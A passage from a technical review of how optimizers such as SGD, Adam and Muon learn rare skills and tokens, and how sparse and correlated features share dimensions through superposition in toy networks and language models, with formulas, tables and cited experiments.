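In another task, a linear network had to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. With SGD, the network learned a shared representation that worked for all 49, but with simplified Muon, the network could translate only the combinations it had seen. These tasks were all small, and Dragutinović and colleagues leave open whether the same happens in large models.

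### Rare skills and background noise

An optimizer that gets better results on rare skills isn't necessarily compensating for rarity itself. In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) trained networks with one hidden layer on three types of example, which made up 60%, 30% and 10% of the data. Each type had its own rule for determining the label from a pair of hidden signs. The inputs also contained a partly reliable cue and a lot of noise.

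Zhang and Liu then froze the weights attached to the background noise at their random starting values, so that the noise still entered the network but the network couldn't adjust to it. The table gives accuracy on the rarest type, where chance is 50%:

| Optimizer | Ordinary training | Background weights frozen | All irrelevant inputs removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 55.6% | 84.9% | 89.6% |
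| Adam | 56.0% | 88.6% | 90.1% |
| Muon | 67.6% | 84.4% | 87.1% |

Muon's 12-point lead over SGD disappeared, although the rare type was as rare as before. In ordinary training, the networks had probably used the noise to memorise individual examples. They saw each of the only about 800 rare-type training examples up to 100 times, unlike a language model trained in a single pass over web text. Freezing also removed many trainable weights, which may account for some of the improvement.

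Muon's higher accuracy came with extreme overconfidence. In an earlier run of the same task, its average test loss was 48, compared with 0.6 for SGD and 1.6 for Adam.

In a second task, Zhang and Liu tried 20 optimizer configurations, and none scored above 50.6% on the hardest group of examples. Freezing the weights attached to irrelevant inputs raised the scores of SGD, Adam and Muon to between 68% and 71%. The choice of optimizer mattered much less here than whether the network could adapt to those inputs.

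The ranking also changed in a test on single parities, with no rare types or irrelevant inputs. For parities of ten signs, SGD reached 85%, Adam 78% and Muon 75%. Muon's best score came at the lowest learning rate Zhang and Liu tried, so a lower rate might have improved it.

### How Adam can underestimate rare tokens

Adam can learn rare tokens faster than SGD but still end up giving them too little probability. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, traces this to how Adam rescales gradients. The gradient pushes a rare token's score up strongly when the token appears and down slightly at every other step. Under SGD, these pushes balance when the predicted probability equals the token's true frequency. Adam divides each push by a running estimate of the recent gradient size, which is largest just after the token appears. This shrinks the upward push, and as the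 estimate decays, later downward pushes count for more.

For a token that appears at regular intervals, and for Adam without momentum, Kar derives the ratio of predicted probability to true frequency:

$$\frac{p}{q} \approx \frac{\kappa}{2\,(e^{\kappa/2}-1)}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{1-\beta_2}{qB},$$

where $q$ is the token's frequency, $B$ the number of tokens in a batch, and $\beta_2$ the setting that controls how long the running estimate lasts. The ratio is 77% at $\kappa = 1$ and 22% at $\kappa = 5$. Lowering the learning rate doesn't change it.

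Kar tested this in a small language model trained on artificial sequences. After training with Adam at $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the model assigned the rarest tokens probabilities that were, on geometric average, about 7% of their true frequencies. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the figure was 94%. With SGD it was 80%, and Kar attributes the shortfall to incomplete training.

The effect should be small in large pretraining runs. With $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and 4 million tokens per batch, $\kappa$ exceeds 1 only for tokens rarer than about one in 80 million. The effect could reach many more tokens in fine-tuning, which often uses much smaller batches. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large language models.

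### Evidence from language models

Apart from Kar's small model, the experiments described so far used artificial tasks or digit images. The most detailed test in a language model comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*. They trained a GPT-style model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about invented people, such as where someone was born. One person appeared in 196,608 training examples, while each of the 16,384 rarest people appeared in only six. After 10,000 steps, the model got the first token of the answer right this often:

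| Training examples per person | Muon | Adam | SGD with momentum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 100% | 100% | 42% |
| 24 | 100% | 89% | 29% |
| 6 | 98% | 26% | 13% |

With Adam, much of the accuracy gap arose because the model learned rarer people later. It reached 31% accuracy on people with 96 examples after 2,000 steps, 30% on those with 24 after 5,000, and 26% on those with six after 10,000. People who were 16 times rarer took about five times as long to reach similar accuracy. This fits Adam's intermediate position in the geometry model. SGD fits less well, since it took only about twice as long to reach 30% on people who were four times rarer.

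The paper's theory also agrees with Liu and colleagues' rotation experiment. It analyses a single matrix that stores many facts, some more frequent than others. A single step of gradient descent learns the rare facts much less well than the frequent ones, while Muon learns all of them almost equally well. Sign descent, standing in for Adam, learns the facts evenly if each uses its own coordinates, but can learn them very unevenly if they share coordinates.

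These questions are written in ordinary language, but they test the recall of isolated facts. On web text, Wang and colleagues measured only the average loss, which after 10,000 steps was 3.57 with Muon and 3.92 with Adam. We can't tell from an average whether Muon's lower loss came from rare patterns. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) reports results separately for frequent and rare tokens in small transformers trained on TinyStories, a collection of short stories. Muon improved faster than Adam and SGD on both groups, so its advantage wasn't confined to rare tokens.

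Two further studies examine how the shape of the frequency distribution affects optimizers. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) analyses a linear model that predicts each word from the one before it. When word frequencies follow Zipf's law, gradient descent does worse as the vocabulary grows. These frequencies are very unequal, but they fall slowly enough that rare words together make up most of the text. *Why Muon Outperforms Adam* (2026) describes training a 9-million-parameter language model on an artificial grammar with equal frequencies and with increasingly unequal ones. Greater inequality raised a measure of curvature from 1.63 to 2.38 for Adam, but only from 1.00 to 1.25 for Muon. The experiment varied the frequencies directly, but it measured curvature, which is only indirect evidence of which features a model learns.

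A lower pretraining loss doesn't guarantee more useful features. In *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026), models trained with Muon on partly corrupted text memorised more of the corrupted sequences and fewer of the clean ones than models trained with AdamW (a common variant of Adam) or SGD. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026), Muon reached a lower pretraining loss than AdamW at every data size tested, from 2.4 to 38.4 billion tokens. But with enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better in fine-tuning and retained more of what they already knew. *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (2026) argues instead that Muon learns the more useful features, based on tests of GPT-2 models on text with typing errors and after fine-tuning.

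Liu and colleagues tried to speed up the learning of rare skills without changing the optimizer. They had no list of the skills in web text, so they used high loss as a sign of rarity and gave each example a weight equal to its loss. In GPT-2 small, this lowered validation loss most when they used the weights for only the first 2,000 of 10,000 steps. Using them for longer reduced the benefit and could slow training. They suspect that the weights increasingly favoured unpredictable tokens, whose loss stays high however long the model trains.

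## How independent sparse features share limited dimensions

A rare feature that gets a strong training signal still needs some of the network's capacity, meaning its dimensions. Features can share dimensions by using overlapping directions, which is called superposition. How well this works depends mainly on how often the features are active at the same time.

### Compressing and restoring a list of features

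The toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced reduces the problem to compression. The input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature values. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, independently of the others. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to restore it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b).$$

The column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction for feature $i$, and the network reads the feature back along the same direction. Before the bias $b_i$ and the ReLU, the readout of feature $i$ is

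$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2 x_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,x_j.$$

The sum on the right is the interference from other features. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by the importance $I_i$ of each feature:

$$L = \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x_i')^2.$$

The simplest case has two features and one dimension. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work it out for features that are either 0 or 1 and are active with probability $p$. The network can give the dimension to one feature and drop the other. If it always outputs the dropped feature's average value, the average squared error is $p(1-p)$. Alternatively, it can store the features in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. When only the first feature is active, the two readouts are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so both values are correct. The network makes a mistake only when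 both features are active, because they cancel and both readouts are 0. The average squared error is then $2p^2$.

Sharing is better when $2p^2 < p(1-p)$, which means $p < 1/3$. For features that are active 1% of the time, sharing gives an error of 0.0002, compared with 0.0099 for dropping one. (Shi and colleagues put the threshold at 1/2 because they assume that the network guesses zero for the dropped feature.)

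Without the ReLU, sharing a dimension does not reduce the total error. The best linear readout of $h$ explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. The unexplained halves of the two features' variance add up to $p(1-p)$, the same error as dropping one feature. Elhage and colleagues found that a linear version of their network represents only the $m$ most important features at any level of sparsity.

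The ReLU removes negative interference but not positive interference. A slightly negative bias reduces positive interference by pushing small positive readouts below zero. It also shrinks the readouts of active features, so the network learns longer direction vectors for them to compensate. For a feature that the network doesn't represent, the bias instead supplies the feature's average value.

Sparse features are rarely active at the same time. With 20 independent features that are each active 1% of the time, 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have exactly one and fewer than 2% have more. If each feature is active half the time, almost every input has several, and their interference adds up. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and five dimensions. Each feature was 30% less important than the one before it. When the features were dense, the network represented the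 five most important ones in a dimension each and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions in pairs, with the two features pointing in opposite directions. Sharing gradually spread to the more important features.

Part of this account now has a rigorous basis. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss of similar networks that use power functions instead of the ReLU. The bounds are tight when the inputs are very sparse.

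### Fractions of a dimension

The capacity of a feature measures how much of a dimension it has to itself:

$$C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}.$$

The sum includes the feature itself, so $C_i = 1$ if its direction is at right angles to all the others. In an opposite pair of unit vectors, the squared overlaps are 1 and 1, which gives each feature a capacity of $1/(1+1) = 0.5$. In a regular pentagon, each vector has two neighbours at 72° and two at 144°. The squared overlaps are 0.095 for the near ones and 0.655 for the far ones, so

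$$C_i = \frac{1}{1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655)} = \frac{1}{2.5} = 0.4.$$

The five features together use $5 \times 0.4 = 2$ dimensions, all that the plane has.

Capacity measures only how the directions are arranged. Two features with opposite directions each have a capacity of 0.5 whether they are active 1% or 90% of the time, but at 90% the network would usually recover both values incorrectly.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes how a network divides a fixed total capacity among features. The marginal benefit of a feature, $-\partial L/\partial C_i$, is the rate at which the loss falls as that feature gets more capacity. If two features share dimensions, shifting capacity to the one with the higher marginal benefit can lower the loss, so at the optimum all features with fractional capacity have the same marginal benefit. A feature gets a whole dimension if its marginal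 benefit is still above this common level at $C_i = 1$, and no capacity if its marginal benefit is below this level even at $C_i = 0$.

The paper solves this exactly for a network that has to compute a weighted sum of squares, $\sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Sparsity enters through the kurtosis $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is high when a variable is usually zero and occasionally large. For $k > 3$, the best allocation is

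$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\cdot\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3},$$

cut off at 0 and 1, with $\lambda$ chosen so that the capacities add up to the number of dimensions.

Suppose four features compete for two dimensions. Each is active 10% of the time, with values spread evenly over a symmetric range, which gives $k = 18$. The formula then gives $\lambda \approx 1.79$ and the following allocation:

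| Importance $v_i$ | Capacity | Marginal benefit at that capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 1.4 |

The most important feature would benefit most from more capacity, but a feature can't use more than one dimension. If the importance of the last feature rises from 0.1 to 0.5, it gets a capacity of 0.15, and the two middle features fall to 0.43 each. One feature's gain reduces the capacity left for the others, even though all four are statistically independent.

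When kurtosis is below 3, each additional increment of capacity is worth more than the one before, so splitting a dimension between features is never the best choice. In this example, kurtosis is below 3 when the features are active more than 60% of the time. The feature with importance 4 then gets one dimension, one of the two middle features gets the other, and the network does not represent the remaining two.

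### Regular shapes and sudden rearrangements

Elhage and colleagues next gave 400 features equal importance and equal frequency, and compressed them into 30 dimensions. The capacities of individual features clustered at a few fractions, each of which matched a geometric shape:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
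| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism is a cube with one face twisted by 45°. Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of placing electrons on a sphere to minimize their mutual repulsion. The network's 30 dimensions are divided into small subspaces at right angles to each other, with one shape in each, so features in different shapes don't interfere.

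Whether independent, equally frequent features tend to form pairs and pentagons also depends on the task. In the sum-of-squares network, features that share dimensions form one large, less regular group, and their capacity changes smoothly with importance. In the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, capacity stays close to 1/2 over a wide range of settings.

Changing how often a single feature is active distorts the shape the features form. Elhage and colleagues started from a pentagon of five features, each active on 5% of inputs. When they made one feature more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed. The other four features formed two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and the network no longer represented the rare feature.

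This collapse is abrupt because the two arrangements are separate solutions. As the feature becomes rarer, the pentagon's loss and the two pairs' loss change gradually until their curves cross. The best arrangement then switches directly from one to the other, so a small change in frequency can remove a feature completely. Because training sometimes settles on the worse arrangement, the researchers had to train each of these two-dimensional networks several times and keep the one with the lowest loss.

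Features also rearrange suddenly during training with fixed data. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacity of every feature over time in a network whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features jumped between capacity values and swapped places, and the loss dropped at the same moments.

### Why full use of capacity produces evenly spread features

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, explain the shapes through the matrix $F = WW^T$. For any direction $u$ of length 1,

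$$u^{T}Fu = \sum_i (w_i\cdot u)^2,$$

which measures how much all the features together overlap with that direction. In the pentagon, this total is 2.5 in every direction of the plane, and the capacity of each feature is $1/2.5 = 0.4$.

They proved that if the capacities add up to exactly $m$, every feature's direction is an eigenvector of $F$:

$$Fw_i = \lambda w_i, \qquad C_i = \frac{\lVert w_i\rVert^2}{\lambda}.$$

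Features with different values of $\lambda$ lie at right angles, so they don't interfere. Features with the same $\lambda$ form a tight frame, so they cover every direction of their subspace equally. For example, three dimensions can hold three features arranged as a triangle in a plane, with $\lambda = 1.5$, and two opposite features along the remaining axis, with $\lambda = 2$. Their capacities sum to $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$.

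*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* had already proved that a network using all its capacity must have this block structure. The newer work adds a way to identify a shape from the eigenvalues and eigenvectors, and tests whether trained networks use all their capacity. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 equally frequent features and 16 to 512 dimensions, the capacities added up to almost exactly $m$, but fell slightly short when the features were very sparse.

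However, full use of capacity doesn't require a regular shape. Many irregular arrangements also cover every direction equally, and the theorem determines the shape uniquely only for simplices, such as the opposite pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron. A large network could therefore satisfy the theorem without containing recognisable shapes such as pentagons.

Small shapes seem to matter less when many features are active at once. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the same kind of network on 10,000 equally frequent features, with an average of $E = 50$ active on each input. In narrow networks, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguished the groups. The network represented one group with vectors of nearly equal length and barely represented the other. As the width grew, the represented group grew smoothly until it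 included every feature.

The split comes from the costs of the two options. Dropping a feature costs the same at any width. Representing it exposes it to interference from the other active features, and this interference weakens as the network gets wider, because the typical squared overlap between two directions is about $1/m$. The network can afford to represent everything above a critical width of about

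$$m^{*} \sim E\ln\frac{n}{E}.$$

With 10,000 features and 50 active at a time, $E\ln(n/E)$ is 265, and the critical width is this number times a constant of order one. With $E$ still at 50, a hundred times more features would raise this number only to 495, so the critical width depends more on how many features are active together than on how many there are in total. Above the critical width, the loss falls roughly as $1/m$.

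### Features with unequal frequencies

Guo and colleagues also made the frequencies decrease gradually with rank. The most frequent features then got vectors first and took up more dimensions. Unequal frequencies lowered the loss but raised the critical width, because the rarest features were the last to get room.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied steeper distributions, in which the frequency of feature $i$ is proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$. They controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, which normally shrinks the vectors in $W$. With positive weight decay, the network represented only the most frequent features (weak superposition). With negative weight decay, which pulls every vector towards length 1, it represented nearly all features in overlapping directions (strong superposition). The same data can therefore lead to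 either outcome, depending on the weight decay.

Under weak superposition, the loss comes from the features that the network ignores. In the ideal case it represents exactly the $m$ most frequent ones, and

$$L \propto \sum_{i=m+1}^{n} i^{-\alpha} \approx \frac{m^{-(\alpha-1)}}{\alpha-1}$$

for $\alpha > 1$ and $n$ much larger than $m$. How fast the loss falls with width then depends on the frequencies. If they don't follow a power law, neither does the loss.

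Under strong superposition, the loss comes from interference. When many more than $m$ unit vectors share $m$ dimensions, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least about $1/m$. A good arrangement keeps most squared overlaps near that value, so the loss also falls as $1/m$. This argument depends only on geometry, so the result holds for many frequency distributions, including some that aren't power laws.

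It stops working when the frequencies fall too steeply. Only about $m^2/2$ vectors can keep their overlaps this small, and the rarer features have to accept larger ones. For steep distributions, the interference among these rarer features appears to dominate the remaining loss. Liu and colleagues found that the loss falls as $m^{-\alpha_m}$, with

$$\alpha_m \approx \max\{1,\,2(\alpha-1)\}.$$

They observed this rule in trained networks and explained its two extremes, but didn't derive it. The table applies both formulas to a doubling of the width:

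| Frequency exponent $\alpha$ | Loss remaining, weak superposition | Loss remaining, strong superposition |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 87% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |

Web text satisfies neither independence nor equal frequency, and the results differ in how much they need these two assumptions:

| Result | Independent features | Equal frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Capacities add up to at most $m$ | Not needed | Not needed |
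| Features that share dimensions have equal marginal benefit | Not needed as such, but the rule assumes that extra capacity never raises the loss | Not needed |
| Features share dimensions only above a kurtosis of 3 | Needed | Needed, since the proof gives all features the same distribution |
| Regular pentagons and polyhedra | Needed | Needed; one unusual feature distorts the shape |
| Critical width of about $E\ln(n/E)$ | Assumed in the main experiments | Needed; unequal frequencies raise it |
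| Loss falls as $1/m$ under strong superposition | Assumed in the toy model | Not needed if $\alpha$ is below about 1.5 |

The assumption about extra capacity may not hold for correlated features, because some overlap between them can help. The regular shapes are the result least likely to appear in a language model. The inverse relation between loss and width is the most promising result to look for, because it can hold even when features have unequal frequencies, and testing it doesn't require identifying individual features.

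### The relation between width and loss in language models

Liu and colleagues looked for this relation in four families of open language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with sizes from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and took its direction from the model's final readout matrix. The models had far more tokens than dimensions, the token vectors overlapped, and their mean squared overlap fell roughly as $1/m$. The researchers then fitted the loss with

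$$L = \frac{C_m}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_{\text{rest}},$$

where $L_{\text{rest}}$ depends on the model family and the test text but not on the width. The fitted exponent was $0.91 \pm 0.04$. From published results on the Chinchilla models, they inferred a similar value of $0.88 \pm 0.06$.

Token frequencies fall with an exponent close to 1, so weak superposition would predict a much slower decline in loss. At $\alpha = 1$, the total frequency of the ignored tokens is proportional to $\ln(n/m)$. With a vocabulary of 50,000, widening a model from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would then lower this part of the loss by only 18%. Strong superposition predicts a 50% fall, and the fitted exponent corresponds to 47%.

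This agreement is good evidence against the simplest form of weak superposition, in which tokens are the features and a model drops the rare ones. But it doesn't show that interference causes the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the measurements support one interpretation of the readout and don't identify the mechanism behind the loss in the rest of the network.

The same exponent can have other explanations. Weak superposition also gives an exponent of 1 if $\alpha = 2$. Token frequencies are only a stand-in for the frequencies of the features that a language model represents, which may fall more steeply. The overlaps are also inconclusive, because random directions in $m$ dimensions have a mean squared overlap of $1/m$ too. Wider models also usually have more layers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that part of the loss comes from processing in those layers, and that their fit can't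 separate this part from the effect of width.

A later paper tries to separate the two. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, fitted the loss with one term each for training time $\tau$, width $m$ and depth $\ell$:

$$L = L_0 + A\,\tau^{-1/3} + B\,m^{-1} + D\,\ell^{-1}.$$

The formula fits the Pythia and Chinchilla models well. For Pythia, though, the researchers had only six models from which to estimate the effects of width and depth and had to fit three constants, and they describe this evidence as less conclusive than the evidence for training time. The Chinchilla data cover more combinations of width and depth. Liu and Gore attribute the $1/\ell$ term to the averaging of errors over many similar layers rather than to superposition, so even in their account an inverse relation can have more than one cause.

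They also discuss the rival view that a model learns frequent features first, so the exponents come from power laws in the data. They suggest this may describe early training, while exponents that don't depend on the data appear later. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) similarly attributes a power law in training time to superposition.

Shi and colleagues recommend testing whether interference predicts how the loss changes with width or feature statistics. To test this, researchers could train language models of the same depth but different widths on two corpora whose feature frequencies fall at different rates. If the models ignore rare features, the exponent in the width term should differ between the corpora. If they represent all features and interference limits them, the exponent should stay close to 1 in both, and only the term's constant $B$ should change.

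## How correlated features share dimensions

Features such as "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, while features for French and German text rarely do. An overlap between features that is harmless in one case can cause errors in the other.

### Correlated and anticorrelated features in small networks

Elhage and colleagues studied correlated and anticorrelated features in their toy network, which compresses a list of feature values and reconstructs it with a ReLU. In a correlated set, a single random draw made all the features active or all of them zero, though their values when active were independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature was active at a time.

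The networks tended to give anticorrelated features opposite directions. Because these features were never active together, sharing a dimension in this way cost nothing.

When the network had enough room, it placed the directions of correlated features at right angles. With less room, it placed them close together, because opposite directions would cancel whenever both features were active. With even less room, it merged the features into their principal component, the single direction that captures most of their variation.

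When two features are correlated, merging them into one direction can produce less error than storing only one. Suppose features $a$ and $b$ are always active together, with probability $p$, and their values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The network has one dimension for both. If it stores $a$ and always outputs the average value of $b$, the average squared error is $p/3 - p^2/4$. If it stores $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, both readouts equal $(a+b)/2$, which approximates each feature but doesn't distinguish them, and the error is $p/12$. At $p = 0.05$, the errors are 0.016 and 0.004.

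Elhage and colleagues trained networks on six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, their directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the two directions in each pair gradually moved closer until they coincided.

In a larger network with two sets of correlated features, the directions within each set were almost at right angles, even though the network as a whole used superposition. If language models do the same, text on a single subject might activate mostly features that hardly interfere with each other.

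### A bag of words from Wikipedia

Correlations in real data are less uniform than in these sets. To study them with known features, Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of network on words from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input was a bag of words, a list of zeros and ones that records which of 10,000 frequent words occur in a passage, but not their order or how often each occurs. They left out very common words such as prepositions, and combined 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs into each passage, which gave about 1.6 million passages for training and 180,000 for validation.

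The network compressed each list to $m$ numbers and then reconstructed it. The interference in each readout is noise when features are independent, but it can carry part of the signal when they are correlated. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Suppose four words always occur together, and the network gives each the same one-dimensional vector, $w_i = 1/2$. When they occur, each word contributes $1/2 \times 1/2 = 1/4$ to its own readout and the other three together contribute $3/4$, so all four readouts are 1. The squared lengths of the four vectors add up to 1, whereas four orthogonal unit vectors would need four dimensions and their squared lengths would add up to 4.

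If "Beatles" were one of these words and occurred alone, all four readouts would be $1/4$. A bias of $-1/4$ would prevent false positives for the three absent words, but it would also reduce the readout for "Beatles" to zero. Constructive interference therefore works best when a word appears alongside the words it usually occurs with.

### Why low-rank solutions need smaller weights

The general argument compares two ways of storing $n$ features in $m$ dimensions by the total squared length of the feature vectors, $\lVert W\rVert^2 = \sum_i\lVert w_i\rVert^2$.

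If interference is noise, each word has to produce its own readout. That requires $\lVert w_i\rVert^2 \approx 1$ for every word, so the squared norms sum to about $n$.

The alternative is to keep only the $m$ directions along which the data vary most. For a network without a ReLU, this is the best solution, and the matrix $P = W^TW$ is then a projection onto those directions. Projecting twice has the same effect as projecting once, so every eigenvalue of $P$ is 0 or 1, and exactly $m$ of them are 1. The total squared length is therefore

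$$\lVert W\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}(W^TW) = \operatorname{tr}(P) = m.$$

If each feature is measured from its average and all the variation lies within the $m$ directions, reconstruction is perfect and the interference on feature $i$ is exactly $(1-\lVert w_i\rVert^2)\,x_i$. The shorter a word's vector, the more of its reconstructed value comes from other words. In real text, some variation lies outside the $m$ directions and remains as reconstruction error.

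With $n = 10{,}000$ words and $m = 200$ dimensions, the squared weights of the low-rank solution sum to about 200, compared with about 10,000 for the alternative. Under weight decay of strength $\lambda$, the low-rank solution therefore has lower loss if its extra reconstruction error is below $\frac{\lambda}{2}(n-m)$.

Tight compression favours the low-rank solution even without weight decay, because separate directions interfere more when there are fewer dimensions. If a passage contains 100 of the words and their unit vectors point in random directions in $m$ dimensions, the interference on a readout has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{100/m}$. That is 0.35 with 800 dimensions and 0.71 with 200, compared with a signal of 1.

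Prieto and colleagues observed the switch between the two solutions in a network with 12 artificial features, whose correlations followed a circle like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. Starting at six dimensions, it had room for six opposite pairs and used those instead, with the ReLU removing the negative interference. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension and the circle was gone.

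### Months, the Beatles and the rest of the vocabulary

In WikiText, "January" occurs more often with "February" and "December" than with "August". When plotted on their two main components, the months form a circle, both in the data and in the vectors learned by a network with 1,000 dimensions. The vectors for "Christmas" and "summer" point towards those of the months they occur with, so "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". A passage that mentions all 12 months hardly affects that readout, because their contributions nearly cancel.

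The researchers trained a linear readout to test whether reading the months required the ReLU. It reached an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with a limit of 0.5 for two independent features in opposite directions. No two months had directions at right angles, so the features overlapped, but the linear readout could still recover them. The paper calls this linear superposition.

This definition sets no minimum for the overlap. A frequent word with a dimension almost to itself would also be easy to read linearly, so the value of 0.98 shows that the ReLU is unnecessary for the months, but not how much their overlap helps to reconstruct them. The circular arrangement is better evidence that the network uses their correlations.

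The test on "Beatles" directly measures how much correlated words help the network restore each other. When the input contained only "Beatles", or only the surname of a band member, the network restored almost nothing. On real passages, the $R^2$ for these words was above 0.5. In 81% of validation passages that contained "Beatles", the readout was closer to the correct value than when the word appeared alone. The bias and the ReLU kept the readout low in passages about similar subjects that didn't mention the band.

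"Christmas" is more frequent and had a readout of 0.2 on its own. Context again helped in 81% of passages. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, words such as "barometric" helped in every passage.

In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a threshold of 0.5 with a linear readout. Another 4,073 passed only with a nonlinear readout, and the remaining 5,405 presumably failed with both. Most of the recoverable words therefore still need the ReLU, so correlation works alongside the filtering of interference described in the earlier toy models rather than replacing it.

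Groups of words also lose their shared structure at different numbers of dimensions. As the researchers added dimensions, the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered curve. A single layer can therefore contain features at several of the stages that Elhage and colleagues found in separate small networks.

### Clusters and circles in language models

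Plots of language models' features often show groups with related meanings, which is hard to explain if training keeps all overlaps small. The bag-of-words networks reproduced these clusters. With 200 dimensions, verbs, names and sports terms formed distinct groups, and the science words included smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, which is also common in language model training.

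A network can form clear clusters of words without representing each word accurately. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed meaningful groups with the words they occur with, although the network reconstructed the presence of each individual word poorly.

The same patterns appeared in a small transformer that Prieto and colleagues trained to report which words had occurred so far in a text. Bag-of-words networks trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, also produced clusters and arranged the days of the week in a circle.

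Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why months form a circle. They start from a matrix that compares how often two words occur near each other with how often chance would predict, approximately

$$M_{ij} \approx \log\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

Suppose the entry for two months depends only on the number of months between them. The matrix then has the same pattern in every row, shifted by one place each time, and the eigenvectors of any such matrix are waves. If the slowest waves are the strongest, the first two components of month $j$ are proportional to

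$$\cos\frac{2\pi j}{12}, \qquad \sin\frac{2\pi j}{12},$$

which trace a circle. The next pair of components goes around twice as fast. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched word vectors trained on Wikipedia and the internal states of a large language model.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) reports eigenvalues of 2.17 and 1.59 for the first circle, and 0.88 and 0.76 for the second, in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. Exact symmetry would make the two values in each pair equal, so the months follow the rule only approximately. The calculation required separating the month "May" from the verb, since only about 16% of occurrences of "may" seemed to refer to the month.

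Karkada and colleagues then deleted every sentence that mentioned two months. In a corpus of only month names, this would remove all information about their order. With the full vocabulary, the months still formed a circle as long as the word vectors had a moderate number of dimensions. The use of many other words varies with the season, so each month's relation to words like "summer" still reveals its place in the year. Here the diversity of the corpus makes the circle more robust, because thousands of features carry the information that a toy model would have to get from 12 features.

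### Circles without correlation

A circle can also form because a task requires it. The standard example is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. The network arranged the numbers in circles even though no two were correlated, since each pair occurred only once across the training and validation data.

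If each number $a$ becomes an angle $\theta_a = 2\pi ka/113$, for some whole number $k$, the network can add two numbers by combining sines and cosines:

$$\cos(\theta_a+\theta_b) = \cos\theta_a\cos\theta_b - \sin\theta_a\sin\theta_b.$$

A full turn returns the angle to its starting point, which accounts for the remainder. The researchers call these value-coding features because the position along a direction encodes a quantity, such as a cosine. The words in the earlier experiments are presence-coding features, which indicate only whether something is present.

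They found value coding in a second task as well, in which a network had to say whether one American city lay north, south-west or in some other direction from another. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been fitted on, with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The researchers then removed parts of the number and city vectors to see which ones the networks needed:

| Part of the vectors kept | Accuracy, modular addition | Accuracy, city directions |
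|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100% | 97.9% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 94.0% | 93.2% |
| Everything except the value-coding directions | 3.1% | 22.4% |

The value-coding directions made up less than a tenth of the dimensions but did nearly all the work.

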